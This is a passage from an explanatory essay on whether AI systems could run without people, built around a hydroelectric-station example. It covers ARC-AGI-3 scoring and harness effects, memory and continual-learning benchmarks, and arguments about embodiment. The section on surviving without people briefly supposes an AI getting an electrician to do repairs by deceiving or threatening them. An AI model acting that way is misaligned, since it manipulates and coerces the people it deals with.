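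Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions lowers the scores of models that rely on trial and error. In a preview contest in summer 2025, the two best entries tried as many moves as they could to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, when the level would be worth at most 4%. A model loses no marks for reasoning, even if it spends an hour on a single key press.

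To set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco, usually ten or a few more per game, and kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The often-quoted claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this threshold. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%.

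momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, calls the comparison of 100% for humans with under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. There is something to this. ARC Prize selected the games for being solvable and then awarded humanity full marks for solving them. But momom2 also describes the score as nearly all-or-nothing, which is too harsh on a formula that gives a quarter of the marks for taking twice as many moves.

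The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (Until a revision in April 2026, it was the second-best player's number.) Few people complete a hard level, so a system that beats the baseline there has beaten successful players, which is more impressive than beating a typical person.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the revised scoring. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's model of that name, which finished five public games no model had finished before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how the model translated the puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself.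 In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games. The difference came from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI said in July that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

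The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the record when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
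|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher with effort set to none than the Standard harness did at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the Standard harness's 62.7% run cost $26,098.

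OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The weights were the same both times, so much of what had looked like weak reasoning was lost context. This also complicates the July comparison between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

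On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, an eightfold increase in about two months. Many reports, including TNW's, instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Anthropic's later model, Claude Fable 5.2, tops one independent index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Astra's efficiency also surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even a model that solved the games to need far more exploration than a person. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they grasp how a game works. On the Standard harness, where Astra chose what to carry forward in its notes, it invented a shorthand for recording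 positions, rules and the next few moves.

### Which harness to judge by

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to win without special help. That harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter is more informative for judging self-sufficiency. A population of AIs running a power station would keep whatever memory software it had and would not lose its reasoning after each action. A system could therefore score poorly on the Standard harness because of a restriction it would never face in operation.

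In judging whether a system had human help, it matters more whether anyone adapted it to the particular problem than whether OpenAI's engineers designed its memory features, since they designed the model too. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made nearly the same distinction when he responded to OpenAI's July results. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, but ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

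In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported that Claude models released before Opus 5 scored 98.98% with a custom harness called Schema. The harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The team also reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better score, which can only raise the average.

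Such results may not carry over to new problems. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for an early group of public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. A similar machine at the power station would handle all the faults the engineers anticipated when they wrote its software, but no others.

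In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own tools. For tu93, it began with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added one for fighting guards and one for predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. PRO-LONG came from a team that had worked on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize, so the result involved some human preparation. Still, a self-sufficient system would need to write and check its own programs in this way when it met a machine that its existing software couldn't handle.

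### How much of this is perception?

ARC Prize designed its games to test perception rather little. It wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning, which is one reason the games wait for the player to act. It says that humans and AI received identical information, but the form differed. A person sees a coloured picture, while a model gets the frame as text, in effect a table of 4,096 colour codes, and has to work out which codes belong together as a wall or a guard.

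Researchers disagree about how much perception limits results on the test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, from November, argues that perception, not planning, governs them. ARC Prize had concluded in its original paper that perception was not what held models back, because in the Duke experiment the right strategy took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% with the grid still arriving as text. That inference is shaky because the Duke harness let the model run code to pick out and transform parts of earlier frames, so the model may have relied on code for some of the perception.

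Games provide better evidence that models can use pictures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* from images alone. Sol also beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But game designers make screens easy to read, whereas a model monitoring a turbine hall through a camera has to tell an oil leak from a wet floor in bad light. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not show that newer models have overcome GPT-5's weakness with rotated shapes, so evaluators should test vision separately, using ordinary photographs and video of the equipment.

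### Expert problems and faulty answer keys

A system that learns quickly also needs to know a lot. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the most difficult of which are in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 in September 2026, which amounts to all but one of the 43 problems in the current version. A lack of expert mathematical ability is now unlikely to be what keeps AI from self-sufficiency.

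However, a mathematician has already defined the problems, left out whatever is irrelevant and made sure there is an answer to check. At the station, much of the work comes before the problem is defined, in noticing that a slight vibration is worth investigating and deciding what would count as an explanation.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong, so a low score may reflect faults in the test more than the model's ability. ARC Prize found a milder fault in its own scoring. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without any way to know which option was right, and a wrong guess could prevent them from finishing in the lowest number of moves. Because the second-best player set the baseline, one person's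 lucky guess could become the standard for everyone, which is partly why ARC Prize switched to the median.

Leaked problems, by contrast, raise scores. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier set of puzzles, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. A developer can get a similar benefit without the secret puzzles by having a model invent similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over, until very little about the real test is new.

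ARC Prize demonstrated the weakness of the public games by releasing a program that replays human moves to score 100% on them. The semi-private games are safer, but ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers and admits a small risk that they will leak. It also can't rule out that a company trained its model on similar games. A near-perfect score from Astra is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules, but a similar score on games that ARC Prize wrote after the model was finished, and ran on its own computers, would be stronger evidence.

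### From a game to a power station

ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 test, wrote in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the test places the same demands on agents as real tasks do, such as novelty and ambiguity. It was more cautious after Astra's result, saying that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

Astra's result shows that AI can work out unfamiliar rules, at least where the rules are stable and the system can remember its own reasoning. This removes one reason for thinking that AI cannot become self-sufficient. It is less clear how flexible the ability is. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that matching people's action counts doesn't show that a model formed the same ideas as they did, or that its reasoning would change appropriately when the evidence changed. One test would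 be to alter a single rule in a game the system had already mastered and see how long it took to notice, since machinery often changes its behaviour in a similar way as it wears.

Another problem is that the test does not count thinking time against the score. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game in computing, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. A self-sufficient population of machines would have to generate the electricity for its own reasoning and respond quickly to faults that worsen while it thinks, such as an overheating bearing.

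Mistakes are also much less serious in a game than at a hydroelectric station, where pressing the wrong key can open the floodgates. Many of the games have an undo action, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level, so it makes sense to press each key once to see what happens.

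## Testing memory and learning from its own data

A machine that has replaced a bearing at the hydroelectric station has learned something about that turbine, such as which casing bolt tends to shear, and must store that knowledge to use it at the next repair. Current AI systems can store what they learn in the text the model is reading, in notes outside the model, or in the model's weights.

### The text the model is reading

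Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The model computes and stores a set of numbers for every token it reads. Before it produces a new token, it compares its current state with all the stored sets and draws most heavily on those that match best. Anything in the window can therefore affect the next token without any training.

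Models can recall facts within their context window very accurately. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about drugs, some of them deliberately easy to confuse, and asked it to recall specific ones. It answered every question correctly, even with the window 97.5% full. At 8,000 facts, the text no longer fit. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored zero at 3,000 facts.

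This kind of storage takes up a lot of space. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the model Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its window, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. In training, the same model kept only 0.075 bits for each token it read. Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so one camera in the turbine hall would fill a million-token window in that time. Each question also costs money, because the model has to process the window's contents again. Zahn and Chana put the cost at $0.57 per question with 7,000 facts.

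When the context window fills up, the harness usually has the model replace older text with a summary, which loses details. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length. It could then answer only 40% of questions about them, and it reported the rest as unknown. The loss of instructions was more worrying. Zahn and Chana also planted 20 unusual rules in a long software project, such as using only European data centres. On average, 91% of the rules survived one summary, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model continued working and broke the missing rules without showing any uncertainty.

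A summary can drop a small but important part of an instruction. *KV-LTM* (2026) describes a test in which a summary kept "use type hints" but dropped "everywhere". At the power station, "check the seal after every flood" could shrink to "check the seal", and with no people left, nobody would repeat the full instruction. Summaries were part of the harness that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but those puzzle games are short, while a system running a turbine would need to retain its instructions for decades.

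### Notes and databases

The harness can also save notes to a disk. After a job, the model writes an entry such as "bearing 3 runs warm after floods". Before a later job, the model searches the database of notes, and the harness pastes the best matches into the window. A disk can hold practically any number of notes, and Zahn and Chana put the cost of a question at $0.002 with their own database, however many facts it held.

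But the search may return the wrong note. Many systems convert each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists, and return the note whose list is closest to the query's. Zahn and Chana tried this on facts that differed only in small details, such as how strongly one drug blocks two related proteins. The top result was right 20% of the time, no better than picking at random among the similar facts. Looking up the exact name and property raised this to 100%, but that requires the machine to have both before it searches. The same problem would arise at a station with several nearly identical bearings.

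A model can also bring up a note that isn't relevant. *When Memories Get Good* describes Kimi K2.5 repeatedly mentioning one that Claude ignored. The essay predicts that such faults will fade, and that better notes and longer context windows will make learning on the job quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough.

Patel disagrees because he doubts that anyone can learn a skill from notes. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner. In his view, every player is still a beginner, however good the notes get. His objection is strongest for physical skills. A note can record that a bolt is stiff, but turning the bolt without shearing it takes fine control of the arm. For facts and procedures, the results below support the essay.

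### Weights and catastrophic forgetting

To store knowledge in its weights, a system turns its experience into examples, trains the model further on them and saves the new file. The knowledge then takes up no room in the context window, and every copy of the file contains it. But the number of weights is fixed, and training needs expensive hardware. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) add in *Learning on the Job* that each update calls for new evaluation and safety checks.

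The typical failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. It happens because both tasks use the same weights. Suppose a tiny model predicts how many degrees a bearing will warm up:

warming = a × flow + b × silt

The model predicts how many degrees the bearing warms as a × flow + b × silt, where flow and silt are each 1 when high and 0 when low. In spring both are high and the bearing warms by 4 degrees, which the model learns with a = 2 and b = 2. In summer the flow is still high but the water is clear, and the bearing warms by only 1 degree. Training on summer data lowers a to 1 but leaves b unchanged, because silt is zero. The summer prediction is now right, but when spring returns the model predicts 3 degrees instead of 4. Weights of a = 1 and b = 3 would have been right in both seasons, but training on one season at a time didn't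 find them.

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two. Learning to add two erased its ability to add one. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that this forgetting is worse in larger language models.

Replay, the simplest remedy, mixes some old examples with the new ones, so spring and summer data together push the model towards a = 1 and b = 3. The system has to store the old examples or, as some researchers have tried, use the model itself to generate imitations of them.

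James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published a different remedy in 2017, which is to protect the weights that matter most to the old task. Training then minimises

error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. This works well when the new task can use weights that matter little to the old one. It fails in the bearing example because summer data can only change a, so protecting a keeps the spring prediction right but leaves the summer prediction wrong.

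Small add-on modules let a model learn without changing its original weights. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, training adjusts only two thin tables of numbers, and the model adds their product to a large table of frozen weights. If the large table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two add-on tables of width 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. But further training of the same add-on can overwrite what it learned earlier, and a system with many add-ons has to pick the right one for each job.

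*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA fine-tuning with summaries, using ten long conversations about software projects and 1,146 questions about their content. Qwen2.5-7B answered 90.1% of the questions correctly with the original conversation in its context window. It answered 43.2% correctly after one round of summarizing and further work, and 36.8% after three rounds. To produce the LoRA training data, a stronger model extracted facts from the conversations and wrote about 20 short practice dialogues for each fact. After training on these dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.4% correctly with neither the conversation nor a summary in its context window.

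The researchers propose doing this every night, so that the model starts each morning with an empty context window and what it learned the day before stored in its weights. But their experiment trained each add-on only once, on all the material together, so it did not test whether many nights of training would damage what the model had learned earlier. It also relied on a stronger model as tutor, which the most capable system in a population would not have.

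Self-distillation partly removes the need for a tutor. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has an expert's demonstration in its context window. The student attempts the task without it, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own attempts, its weights change less than they would if it copied the expert's text. A single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. The demonstrations still came from experts. Patel suggests replacing them with a week of the model's own work, which would remove the need for an expert if the model had drawn the right lessons from that week.

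Some systems already update their weights during use. *CLaaS* trains a model on feedback from its deployment. Patel gives the commercial example of Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. It receives more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. A single power station produces far less feedback, and most of it concerns only that station.

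### Do agents improve at their work?

A high score late in a job may only mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculate

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain measures how much of the possible improvement a system achieves with memory. A system that scores 40% without memory and 55% with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and somebody reorganises the database halfway through. The best gain across all six tasks was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window. Dedicated memory software often did worse. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history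 gave a gain of 20.1%, while a system that maintained a playbook of lessons gave 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback had shown they were wrong.

Newer models do much better. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in 18 simulated workplaces, including a cinema booking system and an emergency dispatch service. Each agent worked through 16 to 32 tasks and had to discover where things were and which rules applied. Agents kept their notes and records between tasks in one run, and the researchers wiped them after each task in the other. The researchers also made 26 changes without telling the agents and checked whether the agents updated their notes.

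| Model | Task score, memory wiped | Task score, memory kept | Needed updates recorded after the first affected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.9% |

By Asawa's formula, Argon's gain is about 75%. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 25.4%, because the tests differ. But GPT-5.4 took both, and its gain was about 15% on this test and between 8% and 20% on the earlier one, depending on the memory system. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from better models and not from an easier test. The agents could also look up only a limited amount, which put those starting afresh at a disadvantage. That limit seems fair for a power station, where checking the state of a bearing may mean shutting down the turbine.

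The agents were worse at correcting their notes. In one kind of change, a delivery folder moves but the delivery rules stay the same, so the agent should change only one line. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which an agent had recorded the old information correctly. The notes contained 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because certain tasks didn't reveal the new facts. Throughout, the notes kept about 90% of what was still true. An agent like this would remember the station well, but it might keep using the old pump's pressure limit for some time after the pump was replaced.

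Feedback on an agent's own work also helps it improve. Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells a memory system, had Mistral Large handle 97 simulated bank enquiries four times each. Its weights stayed fixed, and after each attempt it wrote a rule for next time. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the version without memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it was also given the correct actions after a failure. But the agent was retrying the same enquiries, so the larger figure partly measures its ability to look up answers it had already seen.

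*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) avoids this by making each assignment new. It has 120 professional jobs with five levels each, and later levels build on earlier work. In one job, an engineer maintains the design of a computer chip, first listing the faults, then repairing them, and eventually writing a notice to customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 jobs when given a hint and a second try after each failure.

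The typical system passed the first level in 62.5% of jobs and reached the end in 8.3%. One failure ends a job, so even a system with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would finish only 9.5% of jobs. Later levels also have longer checklists. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether memory helped. According to the exam's paper, measuring that would take a comparison run with the memory reset before each job. The results do show that the harness matters, since the same six models averaged 28.2% with one harness and 16.8% with another.

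### Where the data come from

People contribute to an AI system's training at every stage. They wrote most of the text it first learns from. They also label examples, rate answers, demonstrate tasks, decide what earns a reward, and choose which tasks are worth practising. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Experiments on continual learning also need people's help. More than 50 professionals wrote the jobs and 16,125 marking criteria in *Continual Learning Exam*.

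A system can be self-sufficient even if people helped it in the past. If everyone died tomorrow, the books and trained weights would still exist, and human engineers also learn from people who have died. Reliance on people counts against a system only if it still needs new text, corrections or practice tasks from them, or if it needs knowledge that was never written down, such as some of the craft in chip factories.

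David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is entering an "era of experience". They think human data will stop producing progress, and imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They propose agents that learn over years from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations. Rewards would come from measurable results in the world, such as energy use or exam marks, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs.

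A system can also generate its own training problems. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues released in 2025, one model writes small programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model gets a higher reward for writing puzzles that it can solve only some of the time. It trained without any human-written puzzles and outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them. People still wrote the text used in the model's initial training and chose programming as the subject.

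The standard objection is that these successes come from mathematics and code, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Patel thinks checking is only half the difficulty, because training also needs many attempts from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to repair an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would block them if they all tried to make the same purchase. Patel believes this is one reason models have been slower to learn ordinary computer use, even though success is easy to check. Building a business is even harder to learn, since the result may take years and nobody can rerun the market.

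A machine's performance in running a power station is easy to score, because the power is either on or off and nobody has to judge the result. But its experiments are hard to repeat. A bearing may take years to wear out, and the machine can't wear out the same one many times to find out which grease works best.

Simulation could help. Patel mentions EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plays dozens of imagined moves for every real one, so it would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. He speculates that future models will build their own workplace simulations and practise in them overnight. But a simulated turbine behaves only as its maker expects, so it would be useful mainly for practising known faults.

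### A test lasting months

An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can live on its own data could run the following test.

1. Give the system a real job for at least six months, long enough to overflow its context window many times.
2. On the first day, stop all updates made by people. This covers new weights, rewritten instructions, edited notes, corrections and new practice tasks. The system may change its own notes and weights.
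3. Run an identical copy beside it on the same work, but restore the copy to its first-day state every night.
4. Hire a new employee who has the right general training but has never worked at this site, and provide the same manuals and records.
5. Each month, give all three a hidden exam that mixes new problems, problems like those they solved in the first month, and problems whose correct answer has changed since then.
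6. Record every occasion on which a person helps, including a colleague's answer to a casual question.

The gap between the system and its nightly-reset copy measures what the system has learned from experience. Falling scores on first-month problems show forgetting, and poor scores on changed problems show outdated knowledge. The evaluator should publish the results for every month, because a final figure can hide a long period of failure that a power station, for example, would not survive. In a simulated year of business in *AhaBench* (2026), the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished $495 ahead but averaged a $10 loss over the year, because it recovered only near the end.

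A system passes this part of the judgement if it improves, or at least keeps pace as the site changes. One that stays at its first-month level may be adequate for a stable job, but it will fall behind as parts wear and suppliers change. One that gets worse fails, however good it was on the first day, because it needs people to restore it. The employee's improvement shows how much there was to learn, so if neither the employee nor the system improves, the job was probably too simple to test learning. The evaluator should also compare how each performs without asking colleagues, since a new employee normally learns a lot from them and a self-sufficient AI would have no people to ask.

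In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI agents still lagged behind people in "learning on the job and flexible long-term memory". She thought this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even as they beat experts on single tasks. By late 2026 the best agents could learn the layout and rules of a simulated workplace within a few dozen tasks and use that knowledge well, so her claim about learning on the job now needs qualifying. The same agents were slow to replace information that was no longer true, so her claim about flexible memory holds up better.

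It is harder to say whether the systems still lag behind people, because neither study measured how a new employee would have done. Huang and colleagues compared models with one another, and *Continual Learning Exam* marked them against experts' checklists. The work was also too short to compare with more than an employee's first few weeks at the power station, since each system in the exam's second trial spent between 19 and 102 hours on all 120 jobs.

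## Whether general intelligence needs a body

A machine without a body might remember every repair at the hydroelectric station but be unable to turn a bolt. Researchers have argued for decades about whether such a machine could be generally intelligent, and they often mix up three claims. The first is that a system needs a body to become intelligent, because it can learn some things only by sensing and moving. The second is that a system without a body doesn't count as intelligent, however well it performs. The third is that a system needs a body to survive without people to look after it.

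Only the claim about survival matters for self-sufficiency. An AI that learned everything it knows from books might still keep the turbines running, even if philosophers didn't consider it intelligent.

### Surviving without people

The argument that survival takes a body is short:

1. Every AI runs on hardware, which needs power and cooling.
2. Hardware wears out.
3. Repairing or replacing it means moving physical objects.
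4. If there are no people, only machines that the AI controls can move them.

An AI without such machines will therefore stop sooner or later, however intelligent it is, because it cannot run without power.

Spare capacity can delay the failure of a system that nobody repairs. Suppose a data centre loses 10% of its remaining chips each year and its software moves the work onto the rest. Fewer than half the chips still work after seven years, and fewer than a tenth after 22. In practice the power or the cooling would probably fail first, because thousands of chips share a few pumps and transformers. The two Voyager spacecraft have worked since 1977 without physical repairs, but their power supplies weaken every year, and engineers on Earth keep switching off instruments to save electricity.

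The body of a general intelligence can be a crane, a set of valves and a fleet of trucks, spread over a hundred sites. *An Eye for an 'I'* (Miller, 2025), a University of Amsterdam thesis, defines an embodied thinking thing as one that can sense the external world and directly control the movement of some objects in it. Those objects need not be attached to whatever does the thinking. Miller's examples include a smart-home device that controls the lights and fans, and a paralysed person who moves a machine through a brain-machine interface. By this definition, software in one city that reads the gauges and works the sluice of a power station in another has a body. Control of distant machines is therefore a real substitute for a body of one's own, though it adds cables and radio masts that need repair.

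An AI could also act through people. Miller discusses "proxy actions", such as a spokesperson giving a statement for a president. Similarly, an AI with no robots could get an electrician to replace a transformer by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Software can already affect much of the physical world this way, and an AI might do great harm without owning any machines. But relying on people can't make an AI self-sufficient, because Cotra's test assumes that everyone is dead.

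### Words and the things they refer to

The best-known argument that intelligence itself needs a body concerns meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, and the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. As an argument, it runs:

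1. A purely symbolic system handles symbols by their shape alone.
2. Defining one symbol by means of others only adds more symbols.
3. So the meanings have to come from outside the symbols, and for Harnad they come through the senses.

In his remedy, the system first forms copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. From these it learns the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It can then combine old meanings into new ones. For example, a machine that had learned to recognise bearings and cracks would understand "cracked bearing" before seeing one.

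Tan and Jaiswal (2023) add in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that a sentence is only one interpretation of a scene and leaves most of it out. They ask how anyone knows that a banana of a certain shade is fit to eat, and argue that any explanation ultimately depends on people having eaten similar bananas without harm.

Harnad was criticizing the rule-based AI of his time, and much of his argument doesn't apply to current systems. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the features that tie names to things. Today's models are neural networks, and many train on images and video as well as text, so they can connect the word "horse" with what a horse looks like. The banana example also proves less than it seems to, because other people ate the bananas. Most of us know which mushrooms are poisonous without having tried them. Someone had to use a body to gain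 that knowledge, but the system using it doesn't need a body of its own. The system would still have to run its own tests on anything that no person has ever tried or described, such as a new alloy.

"Grounding" can refer to an ability or to something beyond ability. If an ungrounded machine can't pick out the cracked bearing from a tray of sound ones, it lacks a skill that the station needs, and an evaluator can check this in an afternoon. A critic could still object that the word "cracked" means nothing to a machine that picks the right bearing every time. Harnad makes this objection to purely symbolic systems, whose meanings he calls "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The objection affects only what we should call the machine, because the machine would still replace the bearing if everyone died and its symbols had no human meanings left to depend on.

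### Learning causes by intervening

A body might also be necessary to learn cause and effect. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *Position* that language models learn which things occur together, whereas an agent that acts on its surroundings can learn why they do.

The logic is sound, as an example from the station shows. Suppose that in 100 daily log entries a bearing was both hot and vibrating on 30 days, and neither on the other 70. Perhaps the heat causes the vibration, or perhaps the vibration causes the heat. The log can't settle it, because on either theory the bearing never vibrates on a cool day:

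P(vibration | cool) = 0

Now the machine runs extra cooling water over the bearing every day, whatever else is happening. Statisticians write this as do(cool), to separate making the bearing cool from finding it cool. If heat causes the vibration, P(vibration | do(cool)) is 0. If vibration causes the heat, it stays at 0.3. (It would also stay at 0.3 if silt caused both, so the machine would need another experiment to rule that out.)

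Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein as evidence that acting matters in animals. One kitten walked around a carousel while another rode in it, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. The result is striking, but the tests mostly measured how well the kittens used sight to guide movement, which is very different from reasoning about turbines.

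The argument that general intelligence needs a body is weakest in its step from acting to having a body. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program has carried out an experiment without a body. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by making moves in them. A version of the Dreamer system learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by predicting the results of its choices, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*. Text also helps because it records experiments that people have already done, although books don't cover every individual object, such as one particular machine bearing. Paolo and colleagues partly concede that an agent can act without a body, since they count a network router as embodied if it learns from the traffic it manages.

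A system must therefore be able to learn by intervening, and a program can do this within a software environment. To find out why a bearing runs hot, however, it needs to control a physical valve.

### Brooks and the robots without a plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in the 1980s and early 1990s. The typical robot of the time built a model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones. His robots had no central map, and some walked on six legs like insects.

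He reasoned that most of what animals do all day is of this kind and needs no inner model of the world. Abstract reasoning appeared late in evolution and rests on these older skills. Researchers who start with reasoning have to guess what the senses will supply, and their guesses tend to be conveniently neat. He concluded that AI should start with complete robots in the real world and work upwards.

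*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. An agent could instead work in an operating system or a database. These are also real environments, and experiments in them cost less and take less expertise.

Results so far favour the reply. AI reached expert-level mathematics without first going through a stage of insect-level intelligence. Astra's FrontierMath score and the proposed Navier–Stokes proof both came from systems without bodies, which makes it very hard to maintain that a system needs its own body to reason at a high level. These results don't show that intelligence could arise in a world where nothing had ever had a body, since the models learned from text written by people, who have bodies. But a self-sufficient AI would inherit that text, so it wouldn't have to repeat the embodied history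 that produced it.

Brooks does have a point about speed. When a bearing overheats, a simple link from the thermometer to the shut-off valve is more useful than a model that takes ten minutes to produce a response. A well-designed station would have both.

### What counts as an agent, or as AGI

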